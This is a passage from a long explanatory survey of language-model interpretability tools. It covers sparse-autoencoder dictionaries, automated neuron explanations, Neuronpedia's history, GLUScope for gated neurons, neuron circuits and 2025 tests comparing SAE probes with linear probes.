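A control experiment weakens the result for activations. The researchers shuffled the numbers within each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. Claude predicted the activations of these features better than those of the real ones. Many of the shuffled model's features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", which is an easy rule to state and apply. Activating examples that fit a simple rule can therefore come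 from patterns in the text alone. The promoted tokens are better evidence of what the model learned, because Claude's accuracy on them fell to about chance for the shuffled model.

### Nanda's replication

The paper appeared with a comment from Nanda, who had repeated the work on one of his own models. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda (2023) reports training a dictionary of 16,384 features on a one-layer model with 2,048 neurons and GELU activations, which took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Six of the first eight ordinary features he looked at seemed interpretable, including one for headlines in title case and one for phrases like "and I".

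Nanda then measured how many neurons each feature involves. He squared the feature's decoder weights and calculated what share of the total came from the ten largest squares. If the share was less than 35%, he classed the feature as spread over many neurons. For example, if a direction of length 1 has ten weights of 0.15 and the rest are smaller, the top ten squares add up to 0.225, or 22.5% of the total, so the feature counts as spread out.

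| Type of feature | Share of ordinary features |
|---|---|
| Mostly one neuron | 3.9% |
| Mostly two to ten neurons | 4.0% |
| Spread over many neurons | 92.1% |

Nanda had expected far more features to involve only one neuron or a handful. If his figures are typical, a reader could not identify most features by comparing several neuron pages, because too many neurons contribute a little to each feature. Still, almost every feature's weights were more concentrated on particular neurons than a random direction's would be. He could not rule out that the true features involve fewer neurons and that the autoencoder had added noise. His code also had a bug in how it fixed the length of the decoder directions, which may have affected the results.

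These percentages leave out about 60% of the dictionary. Those features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and the ones Nanda examined made no sense to him. Their encoder weights all pointed in nearly the same direction, and one input activated 95% of them. A browser for this dictionary would have had nearly 10,000 pages of unreadable near-duplicates, even though removing them barely affected the reconstruction. The equivalent group made up only 7% of Anthropic's main dictionary. The difference may be due to Nanda's simpler method for resetting unused features.

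### Features that split

A model has a fixed number of neurons, but researchers choose the number of features in a dictionary, and that choice affects what the features mean. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 in the dictionary of 512 features, three in the dictionary of 4,096, and many more in the dictionary of 16,384. They call this feature splitting.

The three base64 features have different roles. One fires more on letters and another fires more on digits. The digit feature is useful because two digits in a row would normally form a single token, so the token after a lone digit probably isn't another digit. The third feature puzzled the researchers until they decoded its top examples and found ordinary text encoded in base64.

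Other splits are harder to use. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts, such as mathematics. The parallel project's apostrophe feature does not respond to some apostrophes, such as those in "I'll" and "don't", which separate features cover. A page for such a feature can look clear without showing the context that distinguishes it from neighbouring features.

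Bricken and colleagues suspected that there is an ideal set of features, which a small dictionary summarizes more coarsely. They also allowed that there may be no "correct number" of features, for example if some form continuous families. Either way, a feature page is less permanent than a neuron page, because neuron 489 is part of the model and every viewer can refer to it, while feature 3450 is an entry in one dictionary. A new dictionary training run may replace it with several features that have other numbers.

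### What the dictionary fails to rebuild

Bricken and colleagues measured the reconstruction error by running the model with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the real neuron activations. With the main dictionary, this raised the loss 21% as much as setting every neuron to zero did, so the features recovered 79% of the MLP layer's benefit. The dictionary with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%.

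Using a baseline that sets neurons to zero inflates the score, as Nanda's figures show. His autoencoder recovered 92% by the same measure, but fixing every neuron at its average, which preserves no information about the text, recovered 25%. Measured against that average baseline, his autoencoder's score drops to about 89%.

Nanda also noticed that the autoencoder tries to reconstruct parts of the activations that can't affect the model's output. His model's 2,048 neurons write to a residual stream with 512 dimensions, so three-quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activations are lost at that step. Some features may therefore partly describe differences that have no effect on the output.

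Someone browsing cannot see any of this, because the pages describe only the features in the dictionary, not the part of the activations that the dictionary failed to capture.

### Millions of pages

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They used the residual stream halfway through the model rather than the MLP neurons, partly because it has fewer coordinates and takes less compute to process. On a typical token, fewer than 300 features were active, and these explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

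The features were often far more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One responds to mistakes in code in several programming languages, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. Another responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in photographs, and more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

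Here too, single neurons didn't provide the same information as features. For 82% of a random sample of features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Templeton and colleagues also read the pages for 50 random neurons and 50 random features, and found the neurons much harder to interpret.

Features continued to split at this scale. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also had earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

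About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never activated on a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million working features. Reading all their pages at one minute each would take a person about a hundred years of full-time work. The public catalogue offers 1,000 random features from each dictionary, according to a reader's comment on the post *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*.

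Even 12 million features left out much of what Claude 3 Sonnet had learned. The model can name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries. They estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would get its own feature only in a dictionary with about a billion working features. They thought that finding all the features in every layer with these methods would take much more computing power than training Claude had.

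## Neuronpedia: a neuron reference that became a feature browser

In 2023, Anthropic tested feature explanations with Claude as the judge, using a method similar to one OpenAI had applied to neurons earlier that year. In May, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. OpenAI published the results in a neuron viewer, where each neuron has a page with its explanation, a score and text marked with its activations. Johnny Lin built Neuronpedia that summer, starting from OpenAI's data and code.

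### How OpenAI explained and scored a neuron

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI generated explanations for neurons in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI's researchers ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the training data through the model. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts with the highest activation on any token. They gave these to GPT-4 as a list of tokens with the neuron's activation beside each one, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.

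To score the description, GPT-4 used it to predict the neuron's activation at each token in new text, without seeing the real activations. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the predictions are no help. In the invented example below, the description is "days of the week", but the neuron responds only to "Monday" and, weakly, to "May".

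| Token | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0 | 0 |
| on | 0 | 0 |
| Monday | 8 | 10 |
| and | 0 | 0 |
| Thursday | 0 | 10 |
| in | 0 | 0 |
| May | 2 | 0 |

The score is 0.59. If the text had "Easter" instead of "Thursday" and both values were zero, the score would be 0.97, even though the description would be just as wrong about Thursdays.

Bills and colleagues also tried a score based on the neuron's effect on the model's output. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL was running, and compared the resulting change in output with the change from holding the neuron at its average activation. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain that this took too much compute to use widely and that the correlation score seemed a reasonable substitute.

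### Most explanations scored poorly

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* counts about 1,700 above 0.8, or 0.6% of the total. Atkinson and Feucht reported an average score of 0.147 in layer 10. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models. OpenAI found most of the well-explained neurons uninteresting, and found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 didn't explain well.

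Polysemantic neurons are one likely reason, since a short description can't cover several unrelated meanings. Bills and colleagues therefore looked for other directions in layer 10 that GPT-4 could explain. They started from random directions, then repeatedly had GPT-4 explain each one and adjusted it to better fit GPT-4's predictions. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of neurons. Some of that gain comes from adjusting each direction to raise its score, which isn't possible with a neuron because its direction is fixed.

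Lee and colleagues tested whether the prompt format was causing the poor explanations. Putting a number after every token makes text hard to read and uses about four times as many tokens, so they tried simpler formats, including plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. With GPT-3.5 writing the explanations, this format raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 it barely changed the score (0.121 and 0.124), so better formatting would probably not have improved OpenAI's explanations much.

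The explanations did better with human raters than in automated scoring. Five of the paper's authors rated explanations of neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's viewer, without knowing which prompt had produced them. GPT-4's explanations from the original prompt averaged 4.37 out of 5. Lee and colleagues also calculated new scores for neurons chosen by the same rule, using GPT-3.5 to predict the activations, and these averaged only 0.23. The weaker predictor may explain part of this gap. The raters also judged each explanation against the activations on the neuron's page, where a description can look right without being precise enough to predict activations on other text.

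### What a high score misses

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* also tested 300 of the neurons that scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fit each explanation and put them into sentences. The neurons activated on only 64% of these. The researchers then searched a large corpus for text that did activate each neuron, and only half of it fit the explanation. One neuron labeled "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in a test sentence, but responded to part of a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 neurons, those with higher scores did not have more accurate explanations.

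The score comes from only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random excerpts will contain it, so the mistake will almost never lower the score.

The test was stricter than OpenAI's claim in one respect, because it counted any activation above zero as a response. OpenAI said only that a high-scoring explanation accounted for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour, and such an explanation could still miss many weak activations. But a user who reads "days of the week" on a neuron's page will naturally assume that the neuron responds to every day, including Thursday.

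### Neuronpedia as a game

Lin (2025) writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the site began as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, the smallest GPT-2 model. It combined OpenAI's material with data from Neuroscope. William Saunders, who had helped build OpenAI's viewer, gave informal advice.

Lin, a former Apple engineer, put an early version online after three weeks' work. It was a word-association game that required no technical knowledge. Players saw one neuron at a time from layer 6, with the text that activated it most, and either voted for an existing explanation or wrote their own. A language model scored new explanations using OpenAI's method. Lin personally paid about $0.24 for each score, so players could submit only three new explanations a day at first, and later ten.

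The game grew to include pixel art, a leaderboard and a shop. Lin hoped to use the players' explanations to train models that could explain neurons accurately. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

That is weaker evidence of human skill than it sounds, because players could see GPT-4's explanation and try again until they beat it. In comments on Neuronpedia, one player admitted submitting a slightly worse answer because the better one had not beaten GPT-4. Another complained that the correct answer had ranked very low. Lin acknowledged that the scoring method often ignored context. For example, if a neuron responded to "cat" in "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the explanation "the word 'cat'" could score higher than "cat with a color before it".

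### Objections at launch

Lin had listed several reasons the project might fail, including that neurons might be the wrong unit, and several early users thought they were. Nanda called polysemantic neurons a "pretty insurmountable" problem, though not a reason to abandon the idea of the website. He asked for a button that players could press when a neuron seemed to be "a polysemantic mess". Lin agreed to deal with the problem before promoting the site more widely. Besides the button, he suggested adding a warning, letting players vote for more than one explanation, and allowing explanations such as "cat or tomato or purple".

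Combining a neuron's meanings in one explanation would have let the existing method score them together. Lin also considered a separate explanation for each meaning, which would be easier to read for a neuron with four or five meanings but would require a different voting system. Players continued to run into neurons with several meanings, and one comment on the site calls a neuron "a polysemantic mess".

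Another commenter raised an objection that would apply even to a neuron with one meaning. Two neurons might activate on similar text but read different information from the residual stream and write different information back to it, and a page that showed only the text would not reveal the difference. The first neuron this commenter saw had the automatic explanation "words related to expressing personal emotions or feelings", which did not fit at all, but they struggled to find a better one. The commenter proposed letting users label directions in the residual stream as well. Lin liked the commenter's own viewer for such directions and suggested talking further.

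Hoagy Cunningham, who worked on a dictionary-learning project parallel to Anthropic's, also thought directions were a better unit and offered to supply some for layer 6. Lin replied that expanding beyond neurons was a high priority. The game's full release included about 3,000 working features from Cunningham, Logan Riggs and Aiden Ewart.

Some players worried that seeing other people's explanations first would bias their own. Lin was interested in hiding them, but had shown them to discourage near-duplicates such as "banana" and "bananas", which could split the vote and let a worse explanation win.

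### The change to features

The next features came from Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who had trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of GPT-2 Small's residual stream. Lin uploaded about 3,000 features per layer and gave them pages in the style of Anthropic's. In early 2024, with Bloom now guiding the site, Lin ended the game, which had served only part of one research question.

*Announcing Neuronpedia* (2024) presented the site as a shared platform for research on sparse autoencoders. Researchers would upload their dictionaries, and the site would generate feature pages and automatic explanations. It already had more than 600,000 feature pages. Because top-activating text can be misleading, users could also test a feature on their own text. The announcement described the automatic explanations, which GPT-3.5 wrote using OpenAI's method, as "not currently amazing".

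On the question "what if SAEs suck?", the Neuronpedia team was cautiously optimistic and hoped the site would help reveal any failure quickly. One reader asked how anyone would notice if the features described patterns in the text rather than anything in the model. The reply cited Anthropic's dictionary for a model with shuffled weights, whose features looked noticeably different from those of the real model. It acknowledged that the distinction is hard to test, because it may also be useful for a model to represent patterns in its text.

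Neuronpedia has since also hosted evidence against sparse autoencoders. Its releases include *AxBench*, a Stanford project on steering (changing a model's activations to influence what it writes). According to the project's subtitle, even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders.

On 31 March 2025, Lin released the site's code and more than four terabytes of data. Researchers can run their own copy, keep it private and load their own models and dictionaries into it.

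### A neuron page and a feature page

A feature page on Neuronpedia has the same main parts as Anthropic's, including the feature's density (the share of tokens on which it is active). Users can test the feature on new text or use it to steer the model. They can also search for features by the meaning of their explanations, or enter a passage to find the features most active on it. Only the search by meaning depends on the explanations being right.

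The table compares the pages for two units of GPT-2 Small.

| Part of the page | Neuron 1017, layer 6 | Feature 23323, layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One MLP neuron | One direction in the residual stream |
| Source | GPT-2 Small itself | One of Bloom's dictionaries, with its settings |
| Other explanations | Six, of which five mention "vein" or "spirit" | None |
| Automatic explanations | "proper nouns and their associated positions or roles" (GPT-4 Turbo) | "terms related to neural networks" (GPT-3.5) and "references to neural networks" (GPT-4o mini) |
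| Activating text and a test box | Yes | Yes |
| Promoted and suppressed tokens | No | Yes |
| Density | No | Yes |

The feature page gives more information than the neuron's page about how the unit affects the output and how often it is active. Its two explanations agree, but this is only modest support because the models were given the same kind of evidence. Neuron 1017 probably responds to phrases such as "in the vein of" and "in the spirit of", but GPT-4 Turbo's explanation on the neuron's page misses this completely. None of the explanations on that page has a score to help a reader choose between them.

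Neuron 2478, in the same layer as neuron 1017, is a similar case. One user wrote "Games and recreational activities", while GPT-4 Turbo wrote "numbers, punctuations, and academic context-related words". The user explanations of neuron 1737 include "cigar", "heretofore" and the end of the word "barrel", with no obvious connection. GPT-4 Turbo wrote "words related to movement or action" for that neuron, and someone who read only this tidy label would miss the problem Nanda raised.

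### Feature pages with poor explanations

Features can have bad explanations too. Most of Neuronpedia's automatic explanations for GPT-2 Small are labeled *oai_token-act-pair*, which refers to OpenAI's 2023 method with small changes by Lin. So even after moving to features, Neuronpedia still used the method that had worked badly on neurons.

GPT-4 Turbo can describe a clear feature well. It described one as calls for readers to respond, using "let" followed by "us know". But feature 2817 in layer 6 has two conflicting explanations, "phrases related to legal proceedings and court dates" and "punctuation and sentence endings". The explanations for neuron 2817 in layer 6, which shares only its number with the feature, are more consistent. Users described words with spaces or other breaks in them, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote "partial or incomplete words and phrases".

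Feature 39 in layer 2 never activated on the sample of about 3.1 million tokens used for its page. Its explanation is that "neuron 4" did not activate. The same wrong number appears in the explanation of neuron 2771 in layer 0, probably because the unit to explain comes fourth in the prompt, after the worked examples. Feature 39's page still lists ten tokens that it promotes, including "etsk" and "uberty". The site can calculate such a list from the weights, so the list is not evidence that a feature is ever active.

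In May 2025, Lin changed the prompt to also show the explaining model the promoted tokens and to tell it to leave out stock openings such as "phrases related to", according to Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits*. Newer explanations can still go wrong. On one page, the explanation contains hundreds of words of a model's reasoning about the word "fact", including repeated checks that its draft answers are between 3 and 20 words long.

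The cost of explaining features has fallen. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with its method and the open-weight model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. At Lin's original price of $0.24 per score, scoring one explanation for each of the 600,000 features in the 2024 announcement would have cost about $144,000, which may be one reason so many explanations have no score.

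### What the site hosts in 2026

In October 2026, Neuronpedia's front page listed 40 models, up from 11 when Lin released the code. They ranged from GPT-2 Small to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and included recent Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and DeepSeek models. The site had more than five terabytes of data, and users could search more than 50 million features and other vectors. Its dictionaries came from companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Alibaba and from individual researchers.

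Much of the newer material goes beyond pages for single units. Circuit Tracer graphs the steps a model takes to reach an answer, and natural language autoencoders translate a model's activations into text. The front page's list of what users can browse included probes, features, custom vectors and concepts, but not neurons. The site still had pages for GPT-2 Small's neurons in 2026.

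## GLUScope and the case for looking at neurons again

Most of the neuron pages described so far treat a high positive activation as a response and anything near zero as no response. That suits GPT-2, but Llama, Gemma, OLMo and many other current models have gated activations, which can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. In February 2026, Gerstner and Schütze released GLUScope, a viewer designed for such neurons.

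### Two inputs and four sign combinations

A gated neuron has two input vectors, $w_{gate}$ and $w_{in}$, and so computes two weighted sums from the residual stream $r$. In Llama and OLMo, the activation is

$$\mathrm{Swish}(x_{gate}) \cdot x_{in}, \qquad x_{gate} = w_{gate} \cdot r, \quad x_{in} = w_{in} \cdot r$$

Swish is a smooth version of ReLU, $\mathrm{Swish}(x) = x/(1+e^{-x})$. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, but for moderately negative ones it dips to about −0.28. Gemma uses GELU instead, which has a shallower dip. As in an ordinary neuron, the activation then multiplies $w_{out}$.

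| $x_{gate}$ | $x_{in}$ | $\mathrm{Swish}(x_{gate})$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.81 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.81 |

With inputs of (2, −3), the neuron moves the residual stream as far as it does with (2, 3), but in the opposite direction. A list of the highest activations leaves out texts that produce these negative activations.

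The text with (−1, −3) has a positive activation because the two negatives multiply to a positive, but it is unlikely to reach the list. Swish never falls below −0.28, so a text with a negative gate would need an $x_{in}$ of about −19 to match the 5.28 from (2, 3). Texts with two positive inputs will therefore usually fill every place, even if the neuron does something quite different when both inputs are negative.

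### What a GLUScope page contains

Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B, whose training data is public, on a random sample of the same kind of data. The sample has 45,734 texts of at most 1,024 tokens each, about 20 million tokens in all. For each neuron, they counted how often each sign combination occurred. Within each combination, they recorded the average and most extreme values of $x_{gate}$, $x_{in}$, $\mathrm{Swish}(x_{gate})$ and the final activation.

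A neuron's page has a table of these figures, followed by 16 text examples for each entry. Each example stops two tokens after the one of interest. Neuroscope, by comparison, has one list per neuron.

The run took about five days on one graphics processor, and each page takes 30 to 60 seconds to generate. At that rate, generating pages for all of the model's roughly 352,000 neurons would take four to eight months. GLUScope therefore has pages for only a few selected neurons, on the grounds that nobody could read them all. Users can generate more from the stored data without running the model again. By June 2026, Gerstner and Schütze had also published activation data for Gemma-2-2B.

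GLUScope's top-activating lists separate the signs, but each list still shows only the extremes of its sign combination. The lists also come from just 20 million tokens, a small sample next to the 9 billion that Neuroscope ran through GPT-2.

### The "again" neuron

The main example is neuron 31.9634, in OLMo-7B's last layer. Its output weights closely match the direction that makes the model predict "again" and a few similar tokens, while both sets of input weights point in roughly the opposite direction. Gerstner and Schütze wanted to know whether the neuron activates strongly when "again" is a plausible next token or when it isn't.

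Because the two sets of input weights are so similar, they expected $x_{gate}$ and $x_{in}$ to have the same sign most of the time, which would make the activation positive. But $x_{gate}$ is positive and $x_{in}$ is negative 67.7% of the time, which makes the activation negative.

| $x_{gate}$ | $x_{in}$ | Share of tokens | Most extreme activation | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | about 15% for the two rows with positive $x_{in}$ | 3.48 | No obvious pattern |
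| + | − | 67.7% | −5.12 | Before adverbs such as "meanwhile", "instead" and "later" |
| − | + | (included above) | not reported in the paper's text | No obvious pattern |
| − | − | 17.34% | 1.58 | Before "again", or where "again" would fit |

When both inputs are negative, the strongest examples are easy to interpret. Many are on the word "once", as in "once again". Given the neuron's weights, both dot products are negative if the residual stream already points towards "again". Their product is then positive, so the neuron adds more of the "again" direction and strengthens the existing prediction.

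A page of the highest activations would not show this. Its top examples would be "door" followed by "often", and the end of "volcanoes" followed by "body", because those come from the combination that reaches 3.48. Adding a list of the most negative activations would show the adverbs but not "again".

The case shows that the readable part of a gated neuron can lie outside both extremes, but not how often it does. Gerstner and Schütze already knew from the weights to look for "again". The readable combination also covers about 3.5 million tokens of the sample, and the page shows only the strongest few. At an activation of 1.58, the neuron moves the residual stream less than a third as far as it does at −5.12. Gerstner and Schütze did not switch the neuron off to see how much it matters. A negative activation lowers the score of "again", so the neuron may help to rule that word out before other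 adverbs, but this would need a test too.

Their weight analysis was also much faster than collecting text. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), the study that led to GLUScope, comparing the directions of every neuron's input and output weights took less than a minute per model. Storing the texts that activated the neurons most and least took about 25 hours. Gerstner and Schütze plan to add weight-based information to GLUScope's pages.

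### Separate descriptions for positive and negative activations

Transluce, a research lab, had already partly dealt with the sign problem. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected separate texts for the most positive and most negative activations of each of the 458,752 MLP neurons in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, so each neuron has two descriptions.

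The two sides of a neuron sometimes have related meanings. One neuron is strongly negative on places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound. Its positive examples include "east coast", a timestamp in US Eastern time, and the Eastern Sierra. The Eastern Sierra is in California, so the positive side may be more related to the word "east" than to the coast.

Transluce's method splits the activations by the sign of the product, whereas GLUScope splits them by the signs of both inputs. For neuron 31.9634, Transluce's method would group "again" with "door" and "volcanoes", whose stronger activations would displace it.

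A language model wrote 25 candidate descriptions for each side. A second model, fine-tuned for the purpose, predicted activations from each candidate, and the candidate whose predictions correlated best with the real activations was kept. On 100 random neurons, the selected descriptions averaged a correlation of 0.61 on new text, compared with 0.55 for those of a human expert who could revise them using the same scorer. The scorer was trained on machine-written descriptions, which might have biased it towards them, but they also scored higher with a model without that fine-tuning, by 0.38 to 0.34. The database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

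Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the scores rely mostly on top-activating text, and that some behaviour they wanted to explain depended on weaker activations. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. They chose neurons over dictionary features partly because neurons require no extra training.

### Small circuits made of neurons

A better neuron viewer is of limited use if a model's computations are spread over thousands of neurons. Arora and colleagues, some of whom work at Transluce, tested whether this is so by looking for circuits, small sets of units that account for a particular behaviour.

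Their main task was the subject-verb agreement test described earlier, in which Llama-3.1-8B should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They used four sentence templates, with 300 pairs of sentences to choose the units for each and 40 to test them. They scored each circuit in two ways:

- **Faithfulness.** Hold every unit outside the circuit at its average activation and measure how much of the model's preference for the right verb survives. If the preference is 4.0 in the full model, 0 with everything held at its average and 3.8 with only the circuit left running, faithfulness is 0.95.
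- **Completeness.** Hold the circuit itself at its average and leave the rest running. If the preference drops to 0.2, the score is 0.05. Here a low score is good, because it means that nothing outside the circuit can do the same job.

Earlier circuit studies made neurons look much worse than dictionary features, but those studies used coordinates of the MLP's output instead of actual neurons. Switching to actual neurons brought the hundredfold reduction in circuit size already mentioned and removed much of the gap.

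A better way of choosing neurons removed the rest. The usual method, integrated gradients, which the study of knowledge neurons also used, changes a neuron's activation in small steps. Arora and colleagues used ten steps. Their alternative, RelP, replaces the nonlinear parts of the model with linear approximations that are exact for the given input, and then needs only one step.

RelP halves the attribution to each input of a gated neuron, because multiplying each input by its gradient would count the activation twice. For example, when $x_{gate} = 2$ and $x_{in} = -3$, the activation is −5.28, and without the halving each input would be credited with the full −5.28.

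With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, so neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of SAE features. The same neuron at two positions in the sentence counts as two. Neurons were also competitive with SAE features on the same grammatical task in two Gemma-2 models, and neurons have no reconstruction error.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues tested something closer to reasoning by asking the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing a given city. For Dallas, the model has to identify the state, Texas, and then its capital, Austin.

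They found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer and picked out 23 whose Transluce descriptions seemed particularly meaningful. These 23 fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those Anthropic had found with learned features in a different model.

Arora and colleagues tested whether each group did what its name suggests by multiplying all its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the groups' names. Because the researchers chose a factor for each group, this tests what a group can do rather than how strongly it normally acts.

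They then examined neuron 8079 in layer 23 across all 50 questions in their dataset. Its negative-side description concerns "is" in connection with state capitals. By scaling the neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions. In this case, the description gives a reader a fair idea of how the neuron affects the output.

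### Why a small circuit can have unreadable pages

The 23 neurons are 9% of the circuit, and Arora and colleagues chose them based on the neurons' descriptions. Even among these, one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

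The agreement task gives a better idea of what a user would find, because the paper prints an unfiltered list of the top neurons for "The secretaries near the cars". Many have descriptions with no obvious link to grammar, such as the word "Times", Chinese names or chemical production. For a few of the most important ones, Arora and colleagues also read the examples themselves:

| Neuron and sign | Automatic description | What the researchers saw |
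|---|---|---|
| Layer 17, 4140, positive | Words indicating qualities or categories | Plural nouns in several languages |
| Layer 19, 12056, negative | Direct references to objects or concepts | Plural subjects in English, such as "they" |
| Layer 19, 12056, positive | The token "podem" | Plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese, less cleanly |

Some of the trouble is therefore with the descriptions. A reader who knows several languages may recognise a pattern that the automatic description missed.

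But a circuit can also be small when its neurons are polysemantic. Suppose a neuron responds to plural subjects and, far more often and more strongly, to newspaper names. The templates contain no newspapers, so within the task the neuron cleanly separates plural from singular and belongs in the circuit. Its page covers all kinds of text, so it shows newspapers. Both can be accurate, because they describe the neuron on different text.

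A possible remedy is to divide a neuron into parts and describe each one. ROTATE, the method in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), does this using the neuron's weights instead of searching for the text that activates it most. For one neuron in Gemma-2-2B, it separates the gate weights into "channels", including ones for markers of time, negation and programming graphical interfaces. Each channel has its own tokens, description and examples, with positive activations in red and negative ones in blue. To check a description, a language model writes 40 sentences that should activate the neuron and 40 that should not.

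### How sparse autoencoders did on practical tests

Researchers had moved to SAEs because neurons were hard to interpret. In 2025, several teams asked whether SAE features were any better for practical work.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression on the ordinary activations. The comparison covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B. Each SAE probe used only the features that differed most between the two classes, typically 16 or 128 of them.

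The researchers tested how much adding SAE probes to the five methods would help. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

They had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to overfit. But SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results with as few as two training examples, with classes of very unequal size, or with wrong labels. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

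*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a recurring pattern: SAEs looked promising at first, but their advantage disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough method to compare them with.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, reached a similar result on a safety task in 2025. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to detect whether a user wanted to do something harmful, then tested them on different prompts with new jailbreaks (wording designed to get round a model's refusals). The results were:

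- An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks.
- A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data.
- A probe using about 20 features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks.
- Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks than one trained on the original activations, which suggests the SAE had discarded relevant information. As a result, the DeepMind team gave SAE research lower priority. Nanda co-authored both studies.

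### The reply from supporters of SAEs

A linear probe needs labelled examples of something the researcher already suspects. Supporters of SAEs value them mainly for exploration, where nobody knows in advance what to label. Smith and colleagues themselves used SAE features to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. They corrected this before the comparison, so the SAE helped improve the linear probe's training data.

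They said that SAEs were not useless, and saw promise in using them to audit models and investigate unexplained failures. Kantamneni and colleagues were less impressed by such uses because simpler methods had also uncovered the problems in their datasets. But a problem is easier to find with a simple method after an SAE has pointed to it, and neither study measured how much easier.

Supporters can also reply that the tests covered particular SAEs, and that newer designs may do better. Smith and colleagues mention Matryoshka SAEs, which train dictionaries of several sizes nested inside one another. These seem to reduce absorption, a flaw where a general feature fails to activate in some of its cases because a more specific one activates instead. Neuronpedia's *Olmo-3-1025-7B* page lists a May 2026 SAE release that includes a Matryoshka dictionary, so work on them has continued.

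These tests only partly help someone choose between a neuron page and a feature page. Most of the methods that beat SAEs used labels to combine many coordinates, which a single-neuron viewer doesn't do. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a direct comparison by Chaudhary and Geiger from 2024, in which SAE features were worse than neurons at separating different kinds of geographic information. But Anthropic's blind ratings found features far easier to read. The 2025 results weaken the case for training a dictionary to get features, but they don't make neuron pages any clearer.

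### Training models with readable neurons

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI's researchers instead trained models whose neurons have few connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron that can read from and write to only a few places has fewer ways to mix unrelated things.

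They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The parts of the quotation-mark circuit described earlier have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them.

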